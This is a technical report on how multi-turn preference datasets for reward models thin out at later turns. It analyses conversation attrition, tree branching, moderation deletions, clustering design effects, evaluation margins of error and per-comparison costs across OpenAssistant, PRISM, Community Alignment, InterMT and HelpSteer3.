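| Turn | All continue at 70% | Half at 90%, half at 50% |
|---|---|---|
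| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 700 | 700 |
| 3 | 490 | 530 |
| 4 | 343 | 427 |
| 5 | 240 | 359 |
| 6 | 168 | 311 |

The mixed group has nearly twice as many conversations at turn 6, because most of the short conversations drop out early and the rest tend to continue. Applying the rate measured at the first step to all later steps would therefore underestimate the number of deep conversations.

Of the 311 conversations at turn 6, about 295 are programming sessions, whereas the subjects at turn 1 are evenly mixed. A reward model trained on these data could therefore fail to distinguish what people prefer late in a conversation from what they prefer in answers about code. Starting more conversations would add comparisons at turn 6 but leave the proportions unchanged.

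### When branching makes up for the losses

Branching changes the calculation because one message can lead to several continued conversations. Let m be the average number of replies to each prompter's message that get a follow-up. If m is the same at every turn, N opening prompts lead to an expected

N × m^(t − 1)

prompter's messages at turn t, each of which can have its own ranked set. The number grows when m is above 1 and declines when it is below 1. In single-path collection m can't exceed 1, so any loss at all makes the number fall.

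With two replies per message, m is twice the chance that a reply gets a follow-up. The table assumes that volunteers continue each reply independently of the others and that each follow-up gets two replies.

| Chance that a reply gets a follow-up | m | Expected sets at turn 6, from 1,000 prompts | Trees that reach turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 328 | 19% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1,000 | 40% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 5,378 | 83% |

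At the same 70% rate, 168 conversations remain when each follows a single path, while branching produces more than 5,000 ranked sets. A tree with two branches at each turn can lose one and continue along the other, so 83% of trees reach turn 6, compared with 17% of single-path conversations.

With an average of exactly 1, the expected number of sets stays at 1,000 at every turn, but 60% of the trees have died out by turn 6, and the survivors have about two and a half sets each. Reporting only the total would hide the loss of variety in opening prompts.

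The drawback of growth is the amount of annotation it requires. At a follow-up rate of 70%, 1,000 prompts would require about 16,300 ranked sets over six turns. At OpenAssistant's settings, that comes to roughly 245,000 tasks, or two fifths of all the tasks its volunteers completed. Projects therefore have good reason to limit tree size, and the limit overrides whatever m would otherwise have been. In the breadth-first tree of nine messages, m is 2 between turns 1 and 2 and then drops to zero. The size limit, rather than volunteers losing interest, causes all of the thinning at turn 3.

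### Deletion removes everything below a message

Moderation affects deep comparisons more than shallow ones. Kilcher and colleagues explain that deleting a message means deleting its children too, even if they are acceptable, because a reply makes little sense without the message it answers.

A pair at turn t needs 2t + 1 messages to survive: the two replies and the 2t − 1 messages of their history. If moderators delete each message independently with probability d, the pair survives with probability

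(1 − d)^(2t + 1).

| Pair at | Messages it needs | Survives if d = 3% | Survives if d = 5% | Survives if d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 3 | 91% | 86% | 73% |
| Turn 2 | 5 | 86% | 77% | 59% |
| Turn 3 | 7 | 81% | 70% | 48% |

The 5% column is an illustration, but OpenAssistant's rate was probably close to it. In a sample of finished trees in five languages, Kilcher and colleagues count 3,422 deleted messages and 71,359 retained ones, a deletion rate of 4.6%. In OASST2's finished trees, 4.2% of messages were deleted or rejected by reviewers. These shares can include replies removed only because a message above them was removed, so the chance that a message fails on its own is probably lower. But they exclude unfinished trees, which probably contain more bad messages.

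Deletion makes a modest difference to the choice between the two nine-message trees. At a 5% deletion rate, the breadth-first tree keeps 2.40 of its three pairs on average and the single-path tree keeps 2.33. This difference of 0.07 pairs is small enough to accept if the project particularly wants a comparison at turn 3.

The position of a deletion matters more. If moderators remove the last reply on the single path, the tree loses one pair, but if they remove the continued reply at turn 1, it loses all three because the later pairs have that reply in their history. In the breadth-first tree, removing a reply at turn 1 eliminates two pairs and leaves the other branch intact. OpenAssistant's early review of opening prompts reduces these losses. If it catches every bad prompt, a pair at turn 3 has six messages at risk instead of seven, and its chance of survival at a 5% deletion rate rises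 from 70% to 74%.

Real deletions aren't independent. Moderators could remove all of a user's messages at once, and when people submitted text from ChatGPT, the project banned them and deleted their contributions. A small number of volunteers wrote a large share of the dataset, so one ban could remove messages from many trees, along with other people's replies to them. At the same overall deletion rate, though, clustered deletions tend to leave more pairs intact than scattered ones, because several deletions in one conversation may eliminate only one pair.

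Moderators deleted messages for reasons other than abuse. Kilcher and colleagues mention poor grammar and factual errors, and OpenAssistant lists a wrong language tag as a frequent cause. A mislabelled message may be good, and correcting its tag would keep it in the dataset, whereas deleting it at level 1 also removes the whole conversation below it.

### Where the trees ended up

Most trees in both releases consist of a single prompt. Kilcher and colleagues give only a partial breakdown for OASST1, but OASST2 has a full one.

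| State | OASST1 | OASST2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lone prompt awaiting selection | 52,159 | 44,550 |
| Complete | 10,968 | 13,854 |
| Opening prompt under review | – | 4,319 |
| Still growing | – | 3,102 |
| Halted by a moderator or the software | – | 3,089 |
| Aborted for low quality | – | 1,708 |
| Awaiting rankings | – | 20 |
| All other states | 3,370 | – |
| Total | 66,497 | 70,642 |

The lone prompts make up 78% of the trees in OASST1 and 63% in OASST2. They were still waiting in the lottery, and the software hadn't yet opened them for replies. They therefore don't count as conversations that failed before the first reply, and they don't belong in the survival formula's N, the number of conversations that start.

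The number of prompts in the queue also fell by 7,609 between the releases, even though people were still adding prompts. Some of the prompts that had no place by April therefore got one later, although a few may have left the queue because moderators rejected them.

A fairer completion rate excludes prompts that were waiting or under review, and arguably aborted trees too, because many of them may have failed the review of their opening prompt. Excluding both leaves 20,065 trees in OASST2, of which 69% were complete. It is less clear whether to exclude trees that were still growing or being ranked, since they ran out of time but did not necessarily have a problem. Without them, the completion rate is 82%, and the remaining 18% are trees that were halted.

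Most OASST2 trees that started but didn't finish were small. Assuming that prompts under review had no replies yet, the growing, halted, aborted and ranking trees averaged 3.1 messages each. A prompt with two replies makes three messages, so a typical unfinished tree had at most one pair of replies to compare, at turn 1.

The average ready tree grew from about 8.6 messages in OASST1 to 9.8 in OASST2, or 9.3 after removing deleted and rejected messages from the second release. These averages understate the change because OASST2 includes the earlier trees. If those trees stayed the same, the 3,490 ready trees that OASST2 adds would average about 12 or 13 messages. OpenAssistant may have raised the target size after the first release, or volunteers may have extended some of the older trees.

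A breadth-first tree of nine messages has no pair of replies to compare at turn 3. Three more messages can provide one, if they are a follow-up to a turn-2 reply and two answers to that follow-up. At OpenAssistant's settings, this first comparison at turn 3 takes 15 more tasks.

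## How few comparisons remain after the first turns

A dataset can have many comparisons at a late turn and still cover very few conversations. Three counts show whether this has happened: the comparisons, the distinct histories they belong to, and the distinct trees those histories come from.

Suppose a project collects two replies to each of 1,000 opening prompts. Only 25 trees reach turn 3, but each has four prompter messages there, and people rank four replies to each message.

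| | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,000 | 600 | 40% |
| Distinct histories | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| Distinct trees | 1,000 | 25 | 97.5% |

The first row alone gives the misleading impression that the project kept most of its data. A reward model could train on 600 pairs at turn 3, but they would cover just 100 situations, all from 25 requests. If five of those requests were about Python, roughly a fifth of what the model learned about third replies would also be about Python.

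Collecting more replies per message adds comparisons but no histories. Continuing more branches adds both, but only new opening prompts add trees. In single-path collection with two replies per turn, the numbers of comparisons, histories and trees are equal if every conversation has its own opening prompt.

### What six datasets report

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduce Community Alignment, a multi-turn preference dataset from Meta. They compare it with Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and with PRISM, a set of conversations between people in many countries and 21 language models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes PRISM in more detail.

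In the table, a judgement is one person's verdict on all the replies at one turn. A dash means the figure is missing from that row's source. For Anthropic's data, the source is Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

| Dataset | What continues | Replies per turn | Average turns | Maximum turns | Judgements by turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Several branches | Up to 2 | – | 3 | – |
| OASST2 | Several branches | – | – | – | – |
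| Anthropic | One reply | 2 | – | – | – (169,352 in total) |
| PRISM | One reply | Up to 4 | 3.4 | 22 | Up to 8,011 at turn 1, 8,011 at turn 2, 11,150 later |
| Community Alignment | One reply | 4 | 2.6 | 4 | 90,256 at turn 1, 90,256 at turn 2, 52,807 later |
| InterMT | Selected branches | 2 to 4 | – | – | – (32,459 annotations in total) |

The limits for OASST1 are the settings in use when Kilcher and colleagues wrote their paper. The figures by turn for PRISM and Community Alignment are calculated from published totals, assuming that every conversation has at least two turns.

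Neither OpenAssistant release includes counts of comparisons by turn, but anyone who downloads the files can count them, because the files record each message's parent and each reply's rank. Kilcher and colleagues publish enough to calculate a minimum for the total number of sibling pairs in OASST1. The dataset has 69,614 assistant replies and 91,829 prompter messages. Of the prompter messages, 52,159 are lone prompts in the queue, which leaves 39,670 that could have replies. A message with K replies has at least K − 1 sibling pairs, so the dataset has at least 69,614 − 39,670 = 29,944 pairs.

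If no message had more than two replies, at most 14,338 of these pairs are at turn 1, one for each tree outside the queue, and more than half would be at turn 2 or later. The nine-message tree fits this pattern, with two of its three pairs at turn 2. The number of usable comparisons may differ, because some replies may be deleted or unranked, and the limit of two replies may not have applied throughout. The totals also don't separate turn 2 from turn 3.

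For Anthropic's data, Zhang and colleagues list 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, all in English, with one annotator per prompt. Because crowdworkers continued from only one response per turn, each comparison at a late turn should have its own conversation history. But the total doesn't determine how many comparisons are at late turns, since 100 conversations of one turn and 20 conversations of five turns would each yield 100 comparisons.

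PRISM's 8,011 conversations contain 27,172 turns, an average of 3.4 each, and 68,371 replies, or about 2.5 per turn. These averages reveal little on their own. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), which reuses the dataset, kept only conversations with at least two user messages. It removed 488 conversations for language and 60 for personal information. Those removals account for every conversation it dropped, so all 8,011 must have had at least two turns.

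The first two turns therefore account for 16,022 of PRISM's turns, leaving 11,150 for turn 3 and beyond. In principle, those could come from as few as 558 conversations, if each ran to the maximum of 22 turns, or from all 8,011. The number of deep judgements seems ample either way, but the number of distinct conversations they come from could differ by a factor of 14.

### Community Alignment's deep conversations

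Meta's annotators saw four responses at each turn, chose the one they preferred and wrote the next message. They earned $28 to $90 an hour through a data labelling platform, depending on their country and education. The 3,603 annotators came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Of the comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English.

The dataset has 90,256 conversations of two to four turns, with 233,319 choices in total. The first two turns account for two choices per conversation, which leaves 52,807 choices at turns 3 and 4. The number of conversations that reached turn 3 is therefore between 26,404 (29%), if all of them continued to turn 4, and 52,807 (59%), if none did.

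Choosing one of four responses places it above each of the other three but leaves those three unordered, so each choice gives three pairs instead of the six in a full ranking. The 52,807 late choices therefore contain about 158,000 pairs, but these come from only 52,807 histories.

The number of distinct trees is smaller still, because annotators often started from the same place. Pre-written prompts opened 62,295 of the conversations, and at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. If ten people start with the same prompt and the same four responses, then pick different favourites and ask different follow-up questions, their conversations form one tree with ten branches, even though each person followed a single path. At least 25,820 conversations share their opening with nine or more others.

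Zhang and colleagues wanted this overlap at turn 1 because it shows how much people disagree about the same responses. By turn 2 the histories have mostly diverged, so from then on two annotators rarely judge the same replies and their disagreement is hard to measure.

The replies in a pair also have to differ in some way that people care about. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual method, which samples each response independently from a model, produces responses that express very similar values. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses included one that favoured traditional over secular values. When they asked a model to write all four responses together and give them diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

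They then trained models to favour particular values, using another language model in place of the human judge. After fine-tuning on independently sampled responses, the models beat their original versions about half the time, no better than chance. After fine-tuning on the varied responses, they won around 70% to 90% of the time. A large set of comparisons may therefore teach a reward model very little about some preferences. But the experiment used only the first turn of PRISM's conversations, so it doesn't show whether varied responses help as much later in a dialogue.

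### InterMT's 32,459 annotations

*InterMT* instead uses software to create deep conversations, building a tree from each of 15,604 opening questions. In every round, language models propose ten follow-up questions, and the software keeps one to three. The models then write more than ten candidate answers to each of those, and the software keeps two to four per question.

Keeping two questions and three answers per round multiplies the number of paths through the tree by six each time, which gives 7,776 paths after five rounds. The project kept far fewer. It generated at least eight conversations per opening question, or about 125,000 in all, and about 52,600 remained after pruning. Roughly 22,000 of these (41.92%) have five or more turns.

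Human judgements are scarcer. Thirty full-time annotators scored individual turns on four qualities, such as whether the text matched the images, and whole conversations on five, such as whether the assistant kept track of the context. They also compared pairs of turns and pairs of conversations. Their work produced 32,459 annotations, described as preference pairs in the paper's abstract and as sets of annotations in its main text. The paper gives no breakdown by turn.

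The 41.92% figure is for generated conversations, not human judgements, so it doesn't give the share of annotations that cover long conversations. Some annotations also compare whole conversations, so they don't show which reply at turn 4 was better.

The conversations started from at most 15,604 openings, so each tree has at least 3.4 conversations on average. Generating another 20,000 conversations from the same openings would make the dataset look larger without adding any trees.

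### Comparisons from the same tree

Comparisons from one tree tend to succeed or fail together. If a reward model misunderstands the opening request, it may misjudge the replies at every later turn. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they measure the loss of information with the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of comparisons from each tree, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two comparisons from the same tree, such as whether the reward model predicted each preference correctly. If ρ is 0, the results within a tree are unrelated, and if it is 1, they are always the same. Dividing the total number of comparisons by the design effect gives the number of independent comparisons that would be equally informative.

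Suppose a project has 1,000 deep pairs, four from each of 250 trees, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 1,000 pairs are worth about 526 independent ones.

The formula comes from the variance of a sum. If each result has variance σ², the sum of m uncorrelated results has variance mσ². If every two results have correlation ρ, each ordered pair adds ρσ², and there are m(m − 1) such pairs. The total is mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ], which is the variance for uncorrelated results multiplied by the design effect.

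A correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but not an extreme one. For a reward model with 70% accuracy, it means the chance of a correct prediction is 79% after a correct prediction on another pair from the same tree, and 49% after a wrong one. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 pairs would be equivalent to 769 independent pairs, and with 0.6 they would be equivalent to 357.

Adding more pairs to the same trees brings diminishing returns. The table keeps 250 trees and a correlation of 0.3.

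| Pairs per tree | Total pairs | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 500 | 385 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 526 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 645 |
| 16 | 4,000 | 727 |

The last column can't exceed 250 / 0.3, or about 833, no matter how many pairs the project adds. To go higher, the project needs more trees.

The loss is greater when trees are uneven. Suppose 200 of the 250 trees have one deep pair each and the other 50 have 16 each. The total is still 1,000 pairs and the average is still four per tree, but most pairs now share a tree with 15 others. The correct m is the average size of the tree that a randomly chosen pair belongs to, which is 13 here. The design effect rises to 4.6, so the 1,000 pairs give only about as much information as 217 independent ones. The average number of comparisons per tree can therefore hide a serious loss, just as the average number of turns can.

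Comparisons also cluster by annotator. Anthropic's 115 annotators made 169,352 comparisons, or about 1,473 each. If everyone contributed equally and the correlation within a person's results were only 0.01, the design effect would be 15.7, and the dataset would be equivalent to about 10,800 comparisons by independently chosen people. Community Alignment has about 65 choices per annotator, so under the same assumptions its design effect would be about 1.6, and its 233,319 choices would be equivalent to about 142,000. This clustering matters most to someone who wants to know how a reward model would do with people outside the original group.

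These figures apply to estimating an average, such as accuracy. How they apply to training is less clear. Four related comparisons may teach a reward model something that four unrelated ones would not, such as how a preference changes as a conversation develops. But training on 250 trees still covers only 250 opening requests.

### How precisely a small sample measures accuracy

Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether a reward model works at late turns. If the model is right about a share p of n independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is approximately

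1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a reward model that is right 70% of the time, the margins are as follows.

| Independent comparisons | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points |
| 250 | ±5.7 points |
| 500 | ±4.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.3 points |

If a model scores 70% on 100 comparisons, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. A reward model with 61% accuracy would be poor, while one with 79% would exceed the agreement rate of about 73% among OpenAI's contractors.

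Test sets are usually a small part of a dataset, so the shortage is more severe there than in training. The OASST2 files set aside about 5% of messages for validation. At that rate, a dataset with 2,000 comparisons at turn 3 would have only about 100 for testing. The test comparisons should also come from trees that don't appear in the training data. If one branch of a tree is in the training set and another is in the test set, the reward model has already been trained on the opening prompt and perhaps several of the replies, and its score will probably be too high. *InterMT* avoids this by ensuring that no opening question appears in both sets.

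*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of language models' emotional intelligence, has very few comparisons at late turns because only 38 of its 200 conversations go beyond six turns. The paper attributes the shortage of long conversations to the workload for participants, who at every turn reviewed labels of their mood, answered a set of yes-or-no questions, wrote an ideal response and compared three model responses.

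If participants compared every pair of the three responses, turn 7 has 114 pairs, three from each of 38 conversations. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error would be 8.4 points if the pairs were independent. If pairs from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3, they provide only as much information as 71 independent pairs, and the margin grows to 10.6 points. *AttuneBench* found that conversation length was largely unrelated to model quality, which suggests that the shortage didn't distort its overall results. The paper acknowledges that its data provide little evidence about extended dialogues.

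Comparing accuracy between two turns is harder than measuring it at one. Suppose accuracy is 70% at turn 1 and 65% at turn 3. With 5,000 independent comparisons at turn 1 and 100 at turn 3, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so researchers could easily miss the drop or measure one twice as large. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 820 independent comparisons at turn 3, or roughly 1,560 test comparisons with a design effect of 1.9. If the test set is 5% of the data, the project would have to collect more than 31,000 comparisons at turn 3.

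Finding no difference between early and late turns is therefore weak evidence that a reward model handles late turns well, because there are often too few late-turn comparisons to detect a difference.

### Which conversations reach the late turns

Deep comparisons also differ from shallow ones because some people, topics and replies are more likely to keep a conversation going. This can raise or lower measured accuracy. In the earlier example of programming sessions and quick factual questions, programming makes up half of the conversations at turn 1 and about 95% at turn 6. Suppose a reward model is right 75% of the time about code and 65% of the time about facts, whatever the turn. Its accuracy will be 70% at turn 1 and 74.5% at turn 6. The model would seem to get better with depth, but the increase would come only from the change in topics.

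One check is to measure turn-1 accuracy only on conversations that later reached turn 6. In this example, that accuracy would also be 74.5%, so the apparent improvement would disappear. The check needs no new annotation, but the files must record which comparisons belong to the same conversation.

The people who continue may also be unusual. Kilcher and colleagues report a survey of 270 people on OpenAssistant's chat server, in which 89.1% of respondents identified as male and the median age was 26. Active contributors were more likely to respond, and the survey doesn't show who wrote the deep messages. But since a small group wrote a large share of the dataset, a few people's interests could easily dominate the late turns in a small language.

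In Community Alignment, the same person chooses a reply, asks the next question and judges the next four replies. A person who likes short answers will tend to create histories full of short answers and then choose another short one. A reward model could learn that short replies should follow short replies, when the pattern reflects the preferences of one kind of annotator. In OpenAssistant, other volunteers rank the replies, which weakens this link between the history and the person judging what comes next.

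Single-path collection also favors histories with fewer errors, because the earlier replies are usually the preferred ones. Suppose 10% of preferred replies and 30% of rejected ones contain a factual error. If conversations continue only from preferred replies, 19% of the histories at turn 3 contain at least one error. If a model produced preferred and rejected kinds of reply equally often and users had to continue from whatever they got, the figure would be 36%. A reward model trained on the collected data would therefore get about half as many examples of an assistant having to correct its own mistake as users would encounter.

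Anthropic's red-teaming data have the opposite bias. Crowdworkers normally continued from the more harmful response, so late histories should contain more bad behaviour than the model would produce on its own. If researchers pool these conversations with the ordinary ones, the late turns contain unusually good replies on some subjects and unusually bad ones on others. A reward model trained on the pooled data may then appear to have learned how to judge a third reply when it has learned to recognise the type of conversation.

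OpenAssistant asked for a follow-up to every reply whatever its rank, so its deep histories should include more of the lower-ranked replies, though moderators removed the worst of them. *InterMT* selects more heavily. Software removes paths with irrelevant images or follow-up questions that stray too far off topic, and annotators then keep the branches they prefer. This produces coherent long conversations, but real users may well ask the kind of follow-up questions that were removed.

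The source of the replies can also change between turns. In PRISM, the responses at turn 1 come from different models, while all later responses come from the model the participant preferred at turn 1. Replies from one model are likely to be more alike and therefore harder to rank, so lower accuracy at late turns wouldn't necessarily mean that the reward model is worse at judging long conversations.

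### Measurements of reward models by turn

*InterMT* measures the accuracy of judge models by turn. Judge models predict human preferences, as reward models do. The researchers trained them on the first k turns of conversations and tested them on later turns. They started from two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that handles images and text, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

Accuracy at a given late turn improved as the training data covered more of the turns before it. A judge trained on turns 1 to 3, for example, should predict preferences at turn 5 better than one trained only on turn 1. The benefit shrank for test turns further beyond the training data. The paper suggests this is because the models struggle with long-term preferences, earlier turns become less relevant, and what users want changes during the conversation.

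The researchers matched the groups for amount of data and amount of computation, and repeated the test with datasets of different sizes. The judge trained on three turns did better than the judge trained on one, even though it had only a third as many examples per turn if the data were spread evenly. So when the total number of comparisons is fixed, it seems worth giving up some at turn 1 to cover later turns.

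However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. It varied which turns the judge trained on, while a test of sparsity would vary only the number of comparisons at a late turn. Judges trained on more turns also received more long inputs, so their advantage could come from learning to process long conversations, learning what people prefer late in them, or both.

Long inputs could also explain part of the decline at distant turns. The judges accepted at most 8,192 tokens, and the conversations contain an average of 5.33 images, so some of the longest may have approached the limit. Even below the limit, a judge has more to process at turn 5 than at turn 2 and may miss an instruction from the start. Extra comparisons at turn 5 might help, but a better model might also help without them.

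Lower agreement between annotators could be another cause. If late replies are harder to compare, their labels will be less reliable, and even a perfect judge will seem to do worse on them. *InterMT* reports agreement for each quality but not for each turn. Agreement averages about 85% for the four single-turn qualities and 82% for the five whole-conversation qualities. The gap is small, the margins for individual qualities are about 2 to 3.5 points, and the annotators were judging different things, so at most this hints that longer material is slightly harder to agree on.

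*InterMT* also tested models that hadn't been specially trained as judges, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. They agreed with people on 50.3% to 53.9% of pairs of single turns and 50.9% to 54.9% of pairs of whole conversations, where guessing would give 50%. The paper concludes that models judge single turns better than conversations. Its scoring results support this, but its results for pairs don't, and they are too close to chance to show much about the effect of length.

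Two changes to the design would separate the causes. To measure the effect of sparsity, researchers could train reward models on 250, 1,000 and 4,000 comparisons from turn 3, adding turn-1 comparisons so that each model has the same total, and test them all on the same set of turn-3 comparisons. If accuracy kept rising with the number of turn-3 comparisons, a shortage of them was limiting the models trained on fewer.

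Researchers could measure the effect of length by adding an unrelated exchange before comparisons from turn 1, such as a short conversation about the weather before a question about chess. People's preferences between the two chess answers should hardly change. If the reward model became less accurate, the longer input would be the likely cause, because the replies and the number of comparisons would be unchanged.

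## What a usable comparison costs when only the last reply is compared

A project that needs comparisons at turn 6 can take an existing conversation, cut it off after the sixth user message, and ask people to compare two replies to that message. It doesn't have to grow its own conversations to that depth.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a conversation and the user message at which to cut it off.
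2. Get two replies to the message, usually from two different language models.
3. Have several people read the history and both replies and say which reply is better.
4. Combine their verdicts and drop the pairs without a clear winner.

If a project collects more than two replies, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of replies. *HelpSteer* (2023) gives this as a reason for rating replies one at a time.

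### Where the histories come from

*HelpSteer3-Preference*, from NVIDIA, contains 40,476 pairs of alternative final replies. Real users wrote the user messages. Those on general and scientific subjects come from WildChat-1M, which has about a million chatbot conversations and ends in April 2024, and those on code or in languages other than English come from ShareGPT, which has about 90,000 conversations from before April 2023.

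The researchers replaced the chatbot's messages to keep ChatGPT's text out of the dataset, including the conversation histories. They used 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and the two final replies always came from different models.

Because the first reply has been replaced, the user's second message responds to a reply that is no longer there. For example, the user may write "the second option sounds good" when the new reply offers only one. The researchers read about a hundred of these rebuilt conversations and judged such problems too rare to be a major concern. In their guidelines, they instruct annotators to judge the final reply even if the conversation starts with nonsense.

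The histories are mostly short. They average 3.5 "turns", but NVIDIA seems to count each message as a turn. A 3.5-message history that ends with a user message contains 1.25 earlier exchanges, so the average pair falls between turns 2 and 3 as this report counts them.

The spread of the lengths gives a minimum for the share of pairs beyond turn 1. The standard deviation is 4.1 messages, or 2.05 exchanges. For any quantity that can't be negative, the share of cases above zero is at least

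mean² / (mean² + standard deviation²),

which is 1.25² / (1.25² + 2.05²), or about 27%. At least 11,000 of the pairs should therefore be at turn 2 or later. If the share is close to this minimum, those pairs have between four and five earlier exchanges on average. If it is much higher, most of them are shallower.

Final-turn collection can also have a depth limit. NVIDIA restricted histories to 2,000 words. The average final reply is 1,695 characters, or nearly 300 English words, so seven earlier replies of that length would almost fill the limit even without the user messages. Conversations with long answers are therefore excluded at around turn 8.

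### What annotators do with each pair

The three to five annotators can rate either reply slightly better, better or much better, or say that neither is valid. They can't declare a tie, and if the two replies seem equal, they should rate the shorter one slightly better, according to the guidelines.

Choosing a reply is a small part of the task. The same guidelines ask annotators to rate each reply on five scales, write 50 to 250 words on its helpfulness, and explain their preference in a sentence or two. They may search the web to check facts. A project that needed only the preferences could skip most of this writing, though annotators might then read less carefully.

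More than 6,400 people took part. If they shared the work equally, each contributed about 19 of the judgements that NVIDIA kept, compared with about 65 per person in Community Alignment and 1,473 in Anthropic's data. One person's tastes therefore have little influence on the dataset.

### How many pairs survive the filters

NVIDIA keeps only the three scores for each pair that are closest to each other, and excludes the pair if even those three differ by more than two points on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). It then averages the three scores and rounds to the nearest whole number. A result of 0 counts as a tie, which stays in the released files but isn't used to train reward models.

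These rules are stricter than they look because the scale has no zero. Verdicts of −1 and 2 are three points apart, which is more than the rules allow. If annotators disagree about the winner, the only sets that are kept consist of −1s and 1s, and these always round to 0. Every pair with a winner therefore has three retained annotators who all chose the same reply, whereas two votes to one was usually enough in OpenAssistant's merged rankings.

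Keeping only the pairs on which all annotators agree makes the labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. In the earlier model, where each annotator independently picks the correct reply 84% of the time, a majority of three is right 93% of the time. All three agree on about 60% of pairs, and they are right on more than 99% of those. A project with exactly three annotators per pair would therefore need about five judgements per usable comparison instead of three.

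The clearest figures on yield come from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the previous dataset in the series. It lost 10% of its tasks because annotators differed too much, then 22% of the remaining pairs because the overall verdict was 0, which left 7,118 pairs. This implies about 10,100 tasks at the start, of which roughly 70% were usable. At three to five judgements per task, each usable pair took four to seven judgements.

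The filters also make annotators look more consistent than they were. Wang and colleagues measure agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements most and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw verdicts and 0.878 after filtering. The comparable figure of 0.890 for *HelpSteer3-Preference* also comes from filtered data, so it doesn't measure how well annotators agreed before filtering.

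Filtering could reduce the share of deep comparisons if people disagree more about late replies. Suppose a fifth of the collected pairs are deep, and 60% of the deep pairs are usable compared with 75% of the shallow ones. Deep pairs would then make up only 17% of the usable data. NVIDIA's yield could be above or below 70%. Its rule is stricter than before, removing a pair if even one annotator marks neither reply as valid, but its annotators gave fewer hesitant verdicts outside the multilingual part.

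### One formula for both designs

The cost of a usable comparison is

(H + C + R + J) / u,

where H is the cost of the history, C the cost of the two candidate replies, R the cost of reading, J the cost of judging, and u the share of comparisons that are usable. If a comparison costs 7 units and 70% are usable, each usable one costs 10.

| Term | Final-turn pair | Single-path collection | As depth increases |
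|---|---|---|---|
| H: history | Nothing if logged, otherwise the cost of writing or generating it | All earlier turns, including those in conversations that ended too soon | Rises, unless logged |
| C: candidates | Two replies | Two replies | Stays about the same |
| R: reading | Every judge reads the history and both replies | The contributor already knows the history | Rises for final-turn pairs |
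| J: judging | One decision per judge | One decision | Rises if late replies are harder to compare |
| u: usable share | Depends on checks and agreement | Depends on checks and agreement | Probably falls |

The share of usable comparisons can fall with depth even if annotators agree just as often. NVIDIA's annotators skip a task if any earlier reply contains real personal information, so each added message is another chance to lose the pair, as with deletions in OpenAssistant's trees. Automatic checks could catch many of these cases before annotators spend time on them.

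In single-path collection, H depends on which comparisons the project wants. If it wants only the comparison at turn 6, the full cost of the first five turns counts toward that comparison. If it would have paid for comparisons at those turns anyway, the history adds no cost.

### The cost of a comparison at turn 6

Suppose each turn of single-path collection costs one unit and 70% of conversations continue after each turn. Out of 1,000 conversations, 168 reach turn 6. The total number of turns, stopping at the sixth, is

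1,000 + 700 + 490 + 343 + 240 + 168 = 2,941.

Of the 2,941 comparisons, 168 are at turn 6, so each of those costs 2,941 / 168, or about 17.5 units. The same calculation gives 2.4 units at turn 2, 4.5 at turn 3 and 7.4 at turn 4. If the comparisons at all turns are usable, each costs one unit.

To price a final-turn pair, we split the unit into 0.3 for writing the user's message and 0.7 for reading and comparing two replies. Models write the replies at negligible cost. An outside judge also needs 0.3 units to read each earlier exchange. These figures are only illustrative, and we assume for now that one person judges each pair and that all pairs are usable.

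*A logged history.* The judge reads five earlier exchanges and compares two replies, which takes 5 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 2.2 units.

A model can write the history by playing both the user and the assistant. One person then checks the five exchanges, which takes 1.5 units, before the judge reads them. The total is 3.7 units.

When the history is written for the comparison, a person chats with a model for five exchanges and then writes a sixth message. Writing each message takes 0.3 units and reading each of the five replies takes another 0.3, so the history takes 3.3 units. The full comparison takes 5.5 units if an outside judge compares the last two replies, or 4.0 if the writer does.

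| Design | One comparison at turn 6 | The full set of 2,941 |
|---|---|---|
| Single path | 17.5 | 2,941 |
| Final-turn, logged history | 2.2 | 3,412 |
| Final-turn, model-written history | 3.7 | 4,765 |
| Final-turn, history written for the purpose | 5.5 | 7,000 |

The last column shows the cost of reproducing the single-path results with separate pairs at each turn (1,000 at turn 1, 700 at turn 2, and so on). Final-turn pairs are much cheaper if a project needs only turn 6, but a single path is cheaper if the project needs comparisons at every turn in these proportions. A project can also combine the designs.

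In between, the choice depends on how much the earlier comparisons are worth. For every comparison at turn 6, single-path collection also produces 16.5 earlier ones. It matches a final-turn pair with a logged history only if those earlier comparisons are worth an average of at least 0.93 units each, since 17.5 − 16.5 × 0.93 is about 2.2. If the history is written for the purpose, the average only has to be 0.73. A project that already has plenty of comparisons at turns 1 and 2 would probably value additional ones at much less than either figure.

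Higher continuation rates reduce the work of single-path collection, but even if nobody left, reaching turn 6 would take six units, slightly more than the 5.5 for a purpose-written history.

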